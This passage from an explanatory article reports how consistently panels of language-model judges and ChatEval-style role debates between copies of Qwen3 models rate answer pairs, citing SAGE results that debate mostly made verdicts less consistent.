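| Strong | 0.072, 0.067 | 0.250, 0.245 |
| Weaker | 0.133, 0.116 | 0.415, 0.400 |

On the easy pairs, the panels were 7% and 13% more consistent than their best member. One model wrote all the answers in the hard pairs, so they resemble the comparisons a judge makes in training. On these, the panels were only 2% and 4% more consistent, even though they took three times as many judgments as a single judge.

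The panels look better when compared with their average member, with about 13% less inconsistency on the hard pairs. So a panel is most useful to a researcher who doesn't know which judge is best. However, these figures measure consistency on general questions, not accuracy on social conversations. A panel could be perfectly consistent and still inaccurate if its members all overrate the same style.

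### Letting judges debate

Judges can also discuss a case before they decide. Unlike averaging, this could in principle let one judge correct the others. If one judge finds that the seller never agreed to $80, it can quote the relevant line, and the others can revise their judgments.

SAGE tested this with ChatEval, a system in which several copies of one model argue about which answer is better. In this test, the copies played a critic, a psychologist and a scientist.

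| Model | Easy pairs: alone, debate | Hard pairs: alone, debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.129, 0.334 | 0.386, 0.651 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.180, 0.261 | 0.649, 0.518 |

Debate made the verdicts less consistent in three of the four cases. The researchers also tried one round of discussion instead of two, replaced the psychologist with a member of the public, and had the debaters speak simultaneously instead of in turn. All of these did worse than the model without a debate.

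Qwen3-30B on hard pairs is the exception, but three copies arguing still did worse than a single judge that wrote an explanation. The three copies got 0.649, which matches the model's result without a written explanation, while the single judge had already got down to 0.413.

Copies of one model are a poor test of what debate can do, because they share the same knowledge and most of the same blind spots. The roles may even do harm if the copies settle on the psychologist's criteria for one pair and the scientist's for the next, since single judges already contradicted themselves partly because their criteria shifted. A debate between different strong models might go better, especially if one can quote a line of the transcript that the others missed. The experiment covered only two small models from 2025 and general questions, so it does not rule this out.
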